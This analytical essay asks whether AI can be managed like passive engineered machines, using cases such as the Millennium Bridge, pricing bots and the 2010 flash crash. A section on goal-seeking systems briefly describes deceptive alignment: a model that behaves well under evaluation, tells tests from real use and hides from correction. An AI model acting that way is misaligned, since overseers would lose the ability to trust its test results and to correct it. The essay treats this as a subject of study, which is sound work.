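# Adaptive but non-strategic automated systems: where the comparison between AI and passive machines first fails

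## What it means to treat a machine as a passive artifact

Adaptive but non-strategic automated systems are machines and programs that change what they do, or change the conditions around them, without any representation of the people who run them. The main examples are trading programs, industrial controllers that retune themselves, social media recommender systems that pick posts and videos, and algorithms that set prices. These systems fall between two more familiar kinds of machine, passive artifacts and strategic systems. A passive artifact, such as a bridge or an engine, does not learn from experience; its design and wear determine how it responds to a given input. A strategic system chooses its actions using a model of how other decision-makers will respond, including the people in charge of it.

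The middle group matters because of a dispute about what kind of technology artificial intelligence is. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), a New York Times podcast episode, presented the dispute as being over whether AI is something like an alien mind or is similar enough to earlier technologies that their history can serve as a guide. People who take the second view often think of steam engines, bridges and aircraft, all of which engineers manage as passive artifacts. The usefulness of that history depends on what engineers assume when they treat a machine as passive.

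### Machines that came before their science

The comparison entered machine learning as a defence of working without theory. In 2017 Ali Rahimi told one of the field's leading conferences that the practice of machine learning resembled alchemy because theory could not explain many of its methods. Yann LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the artifact has almost always come before the theory, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, and the computer before computer science. He argued that theorists prefer simple phenomena and study complicated ones only when they have practical importance. He also argued that the demand for provable methods had led the field to neglect neural networks for ten years or more. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), the laws of thermodynamics likewise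 became apparent only after a long and confused period of building and improving steam engines.

LeCun, by then chief AI scientist at Meta, used an interview with TIME (*Yann LeCun*) to extend this argument from making machines work to making them safe. He compared the fear that a superintelligent system will escape control on the day someone switches it on to imagining that engineers in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people aboard without testing it. Airliners became safe through decades of fine-tuning, and he expected AI to do the same. The magazine's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error behind today's aviation safety.

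The steam engine is an awkward precedent because its use spread before engineers understood its boiler. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), writes that as high-pressure engines spread in the first half of the nineteenth century, engineers quickly learned a good deal about thermodynamics, the action of steam in the cylinder and the strength of their materials. They understood little about how pressure built up in the boiler or how corrosion affected it, and boilers exploded often and disastrously. Safety devices did not help much because their designers did not know what went on inside the boiler. Accident rates fell rapidly only well after mid-century, once engineers understood the dynamics of steam generation.

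So the history supports LeCun's first claim better than his second. Useful machines do come before the theory that explains them. Safe ones sometimes do too, as with aircraft, but safe boilers came only after the theory, and in both cases people died in the meantime. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, repeats the aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood". People who make this comparison also assume, though they seldom say so, that whatever engineers learned from one accident stayed true of the next machine of that design.

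### Test, add a margin, deploy, monitor, repair

Treating a machine as a passive artifact justifies a routine like the one engineers use for bridges. They work out the heaviest load the bridge is likely to meet and test the materials and structure against it. Because they know their calculations are imperfect, they add a safety margin by building for much more than that load. After the bridge opens, they inspect it for cracks and rust and replace what has worn. They don't need a complete theory of steel, because the margin covers some of what they don't know and the inspections are meant to catch the rest.

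Three terms from control engineering make the routine easier to analyse. The operator is the person or organisation that runs a system and can adjust, pause or withdraw it. The plant is the thing being controlled, such as an aircraft, a motor or a chemical works. In a feedback loop, a system's outputs affect its later inputs. The governor on an old steam engine illustrates all three. The engine spins a pair of metal balls on hinged arms. When it runs too fast, the balls swing outwards and a linkage narrows the steam valve; when it slows, the balls drop and the valve opens again. The engine is the plant, its speed affects its later steam supply through the feedback loop, and the operator is the mill owner, who can reset the governor or put out the fire. An engine with a governor is still a passive artifact, because the rule that connects speed to valve stays the same over years of use.

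Leveson treats safety as a control problem. She argues that accidents happen when the controls on a system fail to handle outside disturbances, broken parts or bad interactions between parts. These controls include managers and regulators as well as physical devices such as valves.

Regulators in aerospace, rail and nuclear power work with safety cases, which are documented arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical version, in which engineers break a claim such as "this flight control system is acceptably safe" into smaller claims about components, procedures and operating conditions, and support each with design checks, test results and proofs. The method depends on the system giving the same outputs for the same inputs, and on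 engineers understanding its components. Once the system has passed, the argument mostly remains valid until the next design change or round of certification.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls safety and reliability engineering particularly relevant to general-purpose AI. It cites their long use in flight control, engine control and nuclear reactors, where the aim is for the whole system to act as intended even when some components fail.

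### Four assumptions

Treating a machine as passive involves at least four assumptions. The division into four is this report's own, made for analysis, and not a standard engineering list.

- Stable behaviour is the assumption that the machine in use responds as the machine that was tested did. A bridge that held a row of loaded lorries on the day of its test will hold the same row next spring, less a little for rust and fatigue.
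- Independent environment is the assumption that the conditions a machine meets do not depend on what it does. The wind over an estuary blows just as hard whether or not the bridge beneath it is swaying.
- Separable parts is the assumption that parts which work alone will work together. A builder who has tested the boiler, the valves and the cylinder one by one expects the engine to run when he bolts them together.
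- Unanswered correction is the assumption that nothing in the system changes its behaviour because operators intervene. An engine that its driver throttles back every afternoon does not start to run differently in the mornings on that account.

Each step of the engineer's routine depends on one or more of these. A test is informative only if the machine stays as it was when tested. The safety margin makes sense if engineers can estimate the worst conditions in advance, which is hard when the machine helps produce those conditions. Engineers can test and replace components one at a time only if the components are separable. An operator who monitors and repairs the machine assumes that the repair removed the fault, not that the system adjusted to the repairer.

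Even for ordinary machines, the four are approximations. In 1940 the deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State began to twist in the wind. The twisting changed the force of the air on the deck, so the load depended on the bridge even though the wind did not, and the bridge fell.

The assumption that parts are separable has the longest list of failures, and Leveson collects several. The clearest comes from a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled both the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred, the computer should leave every setting as it was and sound an alarm. One day a sensor signaled low oil in a gearbox, and the computer sounded the alarm and froze the settings, as specified. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase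 the cooling water, so the flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents vented into the atmosphere. No component had failed, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident. The fault lay in an instruction that looks sensible on its own.

Stable behaviour is harder to pin down, because a machine can lose it in two ways. First, people can change the machine, or the way they run it, after the tests. Leveson recounts how a series of cost cuts at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal removed refrigeration, postponed maintenance and reduced staff, until almost any slight error would have led to a major accident. The equipment was passive, but the organisation kept changing how it was run. Lee and colleagues raise a related complaint about AI. Airlines fly with software that stays frozen after certification, whereas developers keep retraining AI models, connecting them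 to new tools and refreshing their data, and a business that rents a model from another company may get no notice of the change. Such changes undermine old test results, but a strict enough rule about versions would deal with much of the problem. Second, a machine can change its own rule in response to the data it receives. This is harder to deal with, because the change is part of normal operation and no one has to approve it.

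Not every failure after testing means that an assumption about passivity has broken. A tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis, which is available in old records but useless for a forecast. The program had not changed since it was tested. The test was flawed, and the remedy is better testing.

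### The case for ordinary control

The sepsis example comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor. The essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, is the best-developed current case for managing AI by ordinary engineering. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" for technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

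Narayanan and Kapoor think discussion of control focuses too much on two extremes. One is alignment, which means trying to train a model to do what its developers or users intend. They regard this as leaving safety decisions to the machine. The other is having a person review every action. The reviewer either approves actions without properly checking them or slows the product so much that a less safe competitor wins. Narayanan and Kapoor put most of their confidence in methods between these extremes, which they borrow mostly from other branches of engineering and computing.

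A fail-safe returns a system to a safe state when it malfunctions, for example by switching to a simple predefined rule. A circuit breaker automatically halts operations when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. Monitoring compares the system with its expected behaviour in real time, so that a person can step in when the two diverge, and audits make similar checks before deployment and periodically afterwards. Least privilege, a principle of computer security, gives each user or program access only to what its task requires. Verification checks that a system's actions satisfy stated safety properties, and formal verification checks that critical code meets its specification. Narayanan and Kapoor also list redundancy in critical components and designs that let people reverse what a system has done.

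These tools are attractive because, like the bridge-builder's methods, they require little theory. To install a circuit breaker, an operator must choose what to measure and the level at which to stop, but doesn't need to know why the model produces its outputs.

The tools still depend on the four assumptions, though to different degrees. Verification covers only the version that engineers verified. A circuit breaker works as intended if nothing in the system learns to stay just under the threshold. Redundancy depends on the spare parts and the machinery for switching between them causing no problems of their own. Leveson cites a NASA experimental aircraft on which every software problem in flight testing came from the redundancy management system, while the simpler control software worked perfectly. Least privilege seems the most robust, because it limits what a system can reach however the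 system behaves. But permissions can still combine badly, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a phishing attack, where each step, such as reading public profiles or writing a persuasive email, is harmless by itself.

*Unsafe at any AUC* raises a different worry, that some approaches, including monitoring after deployment, push the job of noticing and controlling risk down to operators and users. Aviation checklists work because whole organisations enforce their use, and listing a tool does not create that kind of organisation. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree, since they want regulation to fill the gaps that market incentives leave.

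They also limit their own argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for instance through AI systems that improve themselves.

### Systems that may act towards goals

The main objection to the comparison is that AI systems may come to pursue goals, while bridges have none. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) summarises the argument that as systems become more capable, they will gain agency, roughly the ability to take long sequences of actions towards distant goals without supervision. According to this argument, those goals will probably conflict with human flourishing, partly because developers find it hard to specify what they want, and partly because gathering resources helps with almost any goal. The paper also argues against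 defining AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, because that would exclude the theoretical work that produced the argument.

LeCun rejects the argument, reported by Harding and Kirk-Giannini, that an AI system would accumulate resources because they are useful. In the TIME interview he said that the desire to dominate comes from the evolution of social, hierarchical species and has no connection with intelligence; orangutans are clever and have no such desire. This answers a cruder argument, because the one Harding and Kirk-Giannini report doesn't require the system to want power.

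Narayanan and Kapoor's better reply is that organisations hand over responsibility in stages. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them or ignored traffic laws, an organisation would stop using it long before trusting it with something important. They acknowledge the standard objection, deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well under evaluation and harmfully once it has enough power. They grant that leading models have already shown some deception, but classify it as an engineering problem that developers can handle by inspecting models internally and strengthening the defences around them.

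The disagreement is about two of the four assumptions, stable behaviour and unanswered correction. Promotion in stages protects people if both hold. Stable behaviour means that a system's conduct when little is at stake predicts its conduct when much is. Unanswered correction means that shutting down or retraining systems that fail does not teach the remaining ones to hide. A system that could tell a test from real use, and had goals that depended on the result, would violate both assumptions. Whether the essay's argument extends to AI agents of this kind is still disputed.

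Arguments that contrast bridges directly with scheming machines leave out the systems in between. Trading programs, self-tuning controllers, recommender systems and pricing algorithms break some of the assumptions even though they have no model of their operators, and companies and regulators have managed some of these systems for decades. Their record can show which assumption fails first in each kind of system, and whether testing, safety margins, monitoring and repair were still enough afterward. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on two such cases, with opposite results. The stock market's flash crash of 2010, in which automated high-frequency trading probably played a part, was followed by new curbs on trading, including circuit breakers. They concede that with social media recommender systems, market forces did not align revenue with the public benefit and regulators were slow to act, partly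 because it is hard to trace a particular harm to the algorithm.

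## Reactive, adaptive and strategic systems

Systems between bridges and scheming machines differ in their rule, the relation between what a system senses and what it does. A reactive system has a fixed rule. An adaptive system changes its rule in response to the data it receives. A strategic system has a rule that uses a model of how operators and other decision-makers will respond. The heating of a single flat can illustrate all three.

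An ordinary thermostat is reactive. It switches the boiler on when the room falls below 19°C and off when it rises above 21°C. If the boiler is running and the thermometer reads 20.7°C, the boiler keeps running, and this response doesn't change from one winter to the next.

A thermostat that adjusts its own switch-off point is adaptive. Radiators stay hot after the boiler stops, so the room warms past 21°C. The thermostat measures the overshoot and lowers its switch-off point a little each time. After a week, it stops the boiler at 20.5°C. A reading of 20.7°C, which used to leave the boiler running, now stops it, although nobody has touched the controls.

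Suppose a heating controller is built to burn as little gas as possible, and its operator, the tenant, can override it with a dial. The controller compares several night-time settings and estimates how she would respond to each. At 16°C she will probably wake up cold and turn the dial to 23°C; at 17.5°C she will probably sleep through. It picks 17.5°C. This controller is strategic because its choice depends on how she would respond to each option.

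A controller can predict what the tenant will do without being strategic. It might learn from its records that she turns the heating up at seven, and start the boiler at half past six. This controller is only adaptive, because its forecast of her behaviour does not depend on what it does overnight.

### Purpose and search in early cybernetics

Cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, began with a different way of sorting machines. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classified behaviour by what an observer can detect from outside. They called behaviour active if the object supplies the energy for it, and purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to some final condition. A target-seeking torpedo and an ordinary thermostat both behave purposefully by this definition, but a clock does not, because its orderly motion is not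 directed to any final condition. They held that purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal is used to correct the action.

Their highest category was predictive behaviour, which they divided into orders. A cat that runs towards where a mouse is about to be makes a first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's war work. They were trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would use tracking data to work out where a plane would be when the shell arrived.

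The order of a prediction is the number of paths the predictor must foresee. This scale does not distinguish a target that follows its own course from one that swerves because it has noticed the pursuer, so a machine could make higher-order predictions without becoming strategic. The scale also leaves out machines whose rules change with experience. Purpose in this sense was ordinary engineering by 1943, and a machine can have it without any internal representation of the people in charge.

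W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, built a machine in the 1940s that changed its own rule. His homeostat had four connected units, each with a magnetic needle that currents from all four units could deflect. While the needles stayed within limits, the connections stayed fixed and the machine was reactive. When a needle strayed too far, a switch moved the connections to a new setting, and then to another if that one failed. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* describes the machine as coming to rest only when it found a behaviour that kept the critical variable within limits. It searched by trial and error, without predicting which setting would work.

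An experimenter caused the disturbances, so the homeostat compensated for a person's interference without representing a person. Similarly, suppose the tenant finds the flat stuffy and opens a window every afternoon to cool it. The self-tuning thermostat detects that the room loses heat quickly and retunes itself to heat for longer. Her correction has changed the thermostat's behaviour in the direction she did not want. The assumption of unanswered correction can therefore fail in a system that isn't strategic.

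### Must a good regulator contain a model?

According to a well-known argument, the middle category is unstable. If controlling something well requires a model of it, then a system that successfully controls a flat with a tenant in it must contain a model of the tenant. The theorem usually cited in support is from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970).

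The theorem concerns a system with possible states S, a regulator with possible actions R, and outcomes Z that depend on both. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is low when the outcome is nearly always the same, and an optimal regulator makes it as low as possible. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator's actions are a function of the system's states, which they write as a mapping h from S to R.

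For the proof, suppose that on cold nights a regulator sometimes heats strongly, which gives 20°C, and sometimes weakly, which gives 14°C. If it more often chose the action that gives whichever temperature is more common overall, the outcomes would vary less and their entropy would fall, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator may therefore mix actions in a given state only if they all lead to the same outcome. It can then drop all but one of them without changing the outcome, which leaves a function from states to actions.

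"Model" here means only this function. A two-line table that pairs cold nights with strong heating and mild nights with weak heating qualifies. A regulator that does the same thing every night also qualifies, if that is optimal, because a constant is also a function. The measure of success doesn't require a good outcome either, since a flat that is always at 5°C has zero entropy.

Conant and Ashby note that if the statistics of the system drift slowly, the best mapping drifts too, and the regulator needs a model that varies with time. The self-tuning thermostat is roughly this type of regulator. But its mapping is still a table, even as it changes, and needs no entry for what the tenant would do if the controller acted differently.

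Later writers have also complained that the title of Conant and Ashby's paper claims more than the proof shows. Conant and Ashby conceded in the text that some optimal regulators are not models, and called those regulators unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) say in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the paper does not strictly show what its title claims, even on its own terms, and they credit this point to earlier blog posts. They add that artificial life researchers have built many simple simulated organisms and robots that do their tasks with no apparent model.

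Their replacement covers every good regulator, but it makes the model something an observer attributes to the controller. The observer first decides which combined states of controller and surroundings count as good, such as all those in which the room is between 19°C and 25°C. The controller is a good regulator if there is some non-empty set of good states that the pair never leaves once inside it. For each internal state of the controller, the observer then lists the room conditions that occur with it in that set, and treats the list as what the controller "believes" possible. Virgo and colleagues proved that these attributed beliefs update consistently, in that they never exclude a condition that a careful reasoner would still consider possible.

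A doorstop passes this test. It has only one internal state, so it has only one belief, which never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this but call the doorstop's model trivial, unlike that of a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. Their theorem allows for surroundings that react, so an observer could attribute beliefs about a responsive tenant even to the ordinary thermostat. But if a doorstop can have beliefs in this sense, having them is poor evidence that a system represents its operator.

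### Habits and choices

In 1976 the control theorists Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham proved a more demanding result, a version of the internal model principle for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes. It applies to controllers that remove error completely and continue to do so when the properties of the system they control vary slightly. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) restates the principle as requiring such a controller to use feedback from the error and to contain a model of the process that generates the signals it has to track or cancel.

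Suppose a room steadily loses 1,000 watts, and a heater supplies 500 watts for every degree the room is below its target. The room settles two degrees too cold, because the heater produces 1,000 watts only when the error is that large. Engineers fix this with an integrator, a component that adds up past error and keeps increasing the heat while any error remains. When the error reaches zero, the integrator holds its total and the heater goes on supplying 1,000 watts. The integrator models the heat loss in the sense that its total, like the loss, stays constant when the error is zero. To cancel a loss that rises and falls every 24 hours, the controller needs a component that can keep up a 24-hour cycle on its own.

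Such a component can match a person's habits. If the tenant airs the bedroom from seven to half past seven every morning, a controller with a daily cycle can learn to supply extra heat then. The controller now contains a model of her habit in the sense of the theorem, and it would contain the same model if the draught came from an extractor fan on a timer.

The theorem does not cover a tenant who responds to the controller. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) goes through the assumptions behind a general version, and the first is that the environment receives no input from the controller or the plant. Wonham compares the environment to an orchestra, and the controller and plant to "an attentive but passive audience". Two tenants might both open the window at seven, one from habit and the other because the heating has made the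 room stuffy. As long as the heating schedule stays the same, their records are identical, and a controller that only matches the record will end up in the same state for both. The difference appears when the schedule changes. To represent the second tenant as someone who chooses, a controller would need to estimate what she would do under schedules it had not adopted, and use those estimates to pick one.

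Baltieri and colleagues identify other assumptions that limit where the principle applies. One is that the controller stops responding to the plant once the error is gone. This is false for any controller that must keep correcting for noise to stay within a margin. Another is that each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system. They consider this assumption hard to justify, and without it the controller models the whole system rather than the environment specifically. Wonham himself left adaptation and learning as open questions.

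The claim that adaptive systems do not model their operators should be read narrowly. It means that they do not choose between actions by estimating how an operator would respond to each. Their settings may still contain plenty of traces of what operators usually do. Formal tests of agency also depend on whether a system would adapt if its actions had different consequences. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that an existing thermostat will not adapt if someone alters the heater so that it cools the room.

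### The Millennium Bridge

In the examples so far, the machine adapts. The people using a passive artifact can also adapt, as they did on London's Millennium Bridge, a 325-metre footbridge over the Thames. When it opened on 10 June 2000, thousands of people crowded on to it. The structure could easily carry their weight, but within moments it was swaying from side to side so violently that some of them clung to the rails. It closed for more than 18 months.

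Each step a person takes produces a small sideways force, to the left from the left foot and to the right from the right foot. In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) put this force at about 25 newtons, a tenth of the vertical force. They suggest that the engineers expected these forces to cancel out in a large crowd, which would be reasonable if people walked the same way on a moving deck as on a pavement.

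Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues (2005), in *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge*, explained the sway by borrowing mathematics that describes how fireflies come to flash together. Their first equation treats the bridge as a heavy object on a spring:

M·d²X/dt² + B·dX/dt + K·X = G·(sin Θ₁ + … + sin Θ_N)

X is the sideways displacement of the bridge, M its mass, B its damping (the resistance that drains energy from the motion) and K its stiffness. Each of the N walkers pushes with a force of at most G, at a point Θ in their left-right cycle. A second equation lets the bridge alter the walkers' timing:

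dΘᵢ/dt = Ωᵢ + C·A·sin(Ψ − Θᵢ + α)

Ωᵢ is a walker's natural pace, A and Ψ are the size and timing of the sway, α is a lag, and C measures how sensitive people are to the movement. In a small crowd, the walkers stay out of step and the bridge hardly moves. Past a critical number of walkers, wobble and synchrony appear together and reinforce each other. Strogatz and colleagues estimated C from crowd tests on the bridge. With that estimate, the model reproduced the size of the wobble.

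A later analysis, which shares an author with that paper, reverses the order of events. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, argue that people falling into step is a result of the swaying and not its cause. Picture two walkers who are mirror images of each other, so that their sideways pushes cancel. If the deck slides left beneath them, one walker's leg slants more and pushes harder, while the other's slants less and pushes more weakly. The difference is a net force in the direction the bridge is already moving. On average, then, each person takes away a little of the bridge's damping, and the total is

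c_T = c₀ + Nσ

where c₀ is the bridge's own damping and σ, the average contribution per walker, is usually negative. When N reaches −c₀/σ, the total falls to zero, and any further walkers make small movements grow.

The evidence favours the later account. Belykh and colleagues collected reports of almost 30 bridges and found little sign of synchronised footsteps; the most definitive study estimated that only 20% of the crowd walked in time with the bridge. The Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol swayed in two patterns at once, and neither matched the average walking pace. In simulations, the bridge became unstable even when the walkers stepped at preset times and so could not synchronise. When walkers could synchronise readily, the bridge still became unstable before they fell into step. It is uncertain how people balance on a moving deck. In the simplest model, walkers reduce the sway if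 they place their feet according to their speed relative to the deck, and increase it if they go by their speed relative to the ground. Laboratory experiments give some support to the second behaviour.

On either account, the bridge was a passive artifact that still broke the independent-environment assumption. As at Tacoma Narrows, the load depended on the bridge's motion, but here that was because people responded to the motion. A test with dead weights would have missed the problem, however large the safety margin. Engineers found it by testing with real walkers and fixed it by adding dampers, so ordinary engineering was enough once they studied the bridge and the crowd as one system. Belykh and colleagues warn that bridges can also become unstable when their natural frequency is much lower than that of footsteps, which is about one sideways cycle a second. Designers who blame synchrony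 might miss this risk because they think it is enough to avoid the footstep frequency.

The economists Danielsson and Shin used the bridge to introduce endogenous risk, the risk from shocks that a system generates and amplifies within itself. It arises when individuals react to their environment and their actions also affect it. In a falling market, traders near their loss limits have to sell, which lowers the price and pushes others to their limits. Danielsson and Shin compare standard risk management to roulette, where the bets do not affect the wheel, and say markets are more like poker.

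Danielsson and Shin's description of the bridge depends on the crowd walking in step, which now looks doubtful, but their definition still applies because neither of its two conditions requires that. Their poker comparison goes too far in one respect, since poker players try to read each other, whereas traders who sell because a limit requires it need no view of anyone else. They are more helpful on why tests miss the danger. They say that treating risk as if it came from outside does little harm in quiet conditions. They also report that movement on the bridge grew only slightly until there were 156 people on it and increased sharply when ten more were added, so a crowd of 100 would have given the engineers little warning.

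### "Adaptive" in ordinary use

In the simplest simulation by Belykh and colleagues, the walkers were reactive, not adaptive in the strict sense, because the balance rule they used to place their feet stayed the same throughout. A reflex like this can break the independent-environment assumption, as can adaptation anywhere in the loop.

Engineers often call a system "adaptive" even when its rules are fixed. Adaptive cruise control, for example, typically adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the vehicle in front, using a rule that does not change between journeys. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes contextual adaptation, in which a system changes its behaviour to suit the circumstances, from parametric adaptation, in which it updates the relation between situations and actions. The paper's example of contextual adaptation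 is a language model that responds to earlier parts of a conversation without altering its internal parameters. For parametric adaptation, it gives a robotic gripper that revises how it grasps after successes and failures. Only the gripper is adaptive in the sense used here.

The boundary between reactive and adaptive systems depends partly on how a system is described. A mathematician can describe any adaptive system as reactive by counting its adjustable settings as part of its state, along with values such as an integrator's running total. Engineers will find it more useful to define the "rule" as whatever they held fixed when they tested the system. The self-tuning thermostat passed its tests with a switch-off point of 21°C and now uses 20.5°C, so those tests did not cover the rule it now follows.

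## Trading programs with fixed rules and the 2010 flash crash

In the spring of 2011, two Amazon booksellers, profnath and bordeebook, were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54. Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, worked out the cause and described it in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Each seller was using a program that set its price as a fixed multiple of the other's. Once a day, profnath's program changed its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's program changed its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

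Each rule makes commercial sense by itself. Profnath multiplied bordeebook's price by a number just below one, which kept its own copy slightly cheaper. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't have the book. It had far more good customer ratings than most sellers, so a buyer might pay extra to order from it. Bordeebook would then buy profnath's copy and resell it at a profit.

Together, the two rules multiply each price by 0.9983 × 1.270589 in every round. That is about 1.2684, a rise of nearly 27%. The number of rounds n that takes a $100 book to the peak price is given by

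100 × 1.2684ⁿ = 23,698,655.93

n = ln(236,987) / ln(1.2684) ≈ 12.38 / 0.238 ≈ 52

At one round a day, the climb takes about seven and a half weeks. The formula also fits the period Eisen watched. Bordeebook's price reached $3,536,675.57 on his second day, and by the formula, eight more rounds bring it to its 18 April peak.

The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, which is 1.270589 times as much. If the sellers had changed nothing else, the climb would have started again from there. A price ceiling in either program would have stopped the climb. So would cutting bordeebook's markup to about 0.17% or less, since prices grow whenever its multiple is above 1/0.9983, or about 1.0017.

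Both programs were reactive, because neither ever changed the multiple it applied to its rival's price. Tested against a rival with a steady price, either program would have changed its own price once and then held it. Each program's behaviour was stable throughout, but the assumption that the parts could be treated separately failed.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

A much larger loop ran through the American financial markets on 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index of large US companies lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen minutes. No economic news explained the fall, as Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin point out in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2016). The standard account comes from a joint report by two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).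 The report drew on early work for Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues' *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market* (2017), which remains the most detailed study of who traded what.

The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. One contract was then worth about $55,000. E-minis trade on an electronic platform run by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where a computer matches buy orders with sell orders. Unmatched orders wait in a list called the order book. A large seller uses up the best waiting bids and then has to accept lower ones, so the price falls unless new buyers arrive, and nobody in this market has a duty to keep bidding.

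At 2:32 p.m. New York time, after a day of falling prices, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as insurance against a fall in the shares it owned. Aldrich and colleagues identify the company as Waddell & Reed. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". The rule looks cautious because it limits the seller to a small share of trading and slows the sale when trading is thin.

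Some of the first buyers were intermediaries, firms that buy from people who want to sell now, then resell a little later to people who want to buy. They make money by trading often and holding little. Kirilenko and colleagues found that together they never held more than 6,000 contracts, or 8% of what the fund company meant to sell. Other buyers were arbitrageurs, who bought E-minis and sold the matching shares at the same time, which carried the selling pressure into the stock market.

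Once the intermediaries held as much as they were willing to, they sold, often to other intermediaries. According to the regulators' report, in one 14-second stretch just before the bottom, the high-frequency traders, the fastest of these firms, traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than they began with. The selling program counted these trades as volume like any other.

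A simplified calculation shows why that matters. Let U be the number of contracts that other people trade each minute for their own reasons, and S the number that the program sells. Let m be the number of times each of the program's contracts changes hands before it reaches someone who keeps it. If the program counts all of this as volume, its sales in the next minute are

S(next) = 0.09 × (U + m·S)

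If each contract changes hands once, sales settle at about a tenth of U, as the fund company would have expected. If each changes hands five times, sales settle at 16% of U, and at ten times they settle at 90%. Above 1/0.09, or about eleven times, sales grow every minute and never settle, for the same reason that the booksellers' prices kept rising.

The formula is only an illustration, because the actual resale rate varied from second to second. But trading did speed up greatly. The program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45. If it kept to its 9% target, the market was trading about 30,000 contracts a minute, compared with an average of about 5,900 over the three previous days. Some of that increase came from other people trading in alarm, and some from the same contracts being resold repeatedly.

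By 2:45:28, bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the order book, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds, though traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its earlier level.

Many individual shares were still falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

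### What the fastest traders did as prices fell

Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether the trading programs behaved differently in the crash from the way they behaved on an ordinary day. They used records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, in which more than 15,000 accounts took part. They classed accounts that traded a lot but held little as intermediaries, and labelled the 16 most active of these High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. They measured how each group's holdings changed each second in relation to price changes in that second and the 20 seconds before. They then checked whether the relationship on the three quiet days still held during the crash.

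The High Frequency Traders' trading pattern as a whole showed no significant change while prices fell. The Market Makers' pattern did change, and according to the regulators' report, fewer of them were trading during parts of the crash.

On all four days, the High Frequency Traders tended to buy in the seconds when the price rose and sell in those when it fell. A conventional market maker buys when others are rushing to sell, so its holdings tend to rise as the price falls. Kirilenko and colleagues think the high-frequency pattern fits a strategy of taking offers that slower traders have not yet updated. This normally has little effect on the market, because the amounts are small and someone else soon wants the contracts. But shortly before the pause on 6 May, the same accounts sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought minutes earlier, and the price dropped further.

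So the market's behaviour changed even though its most active participants behaved much as before. This counts against the assumption that the parts are separable, but supports the assumption that their behaviour is stable. The independent-environment assumption also failed, because the fund company's program responded to a trading volume that its own sales had increased. Trading firms usually test a program against recorded prices, which don't respond to new orders, so such a test would probably have missed both problems.

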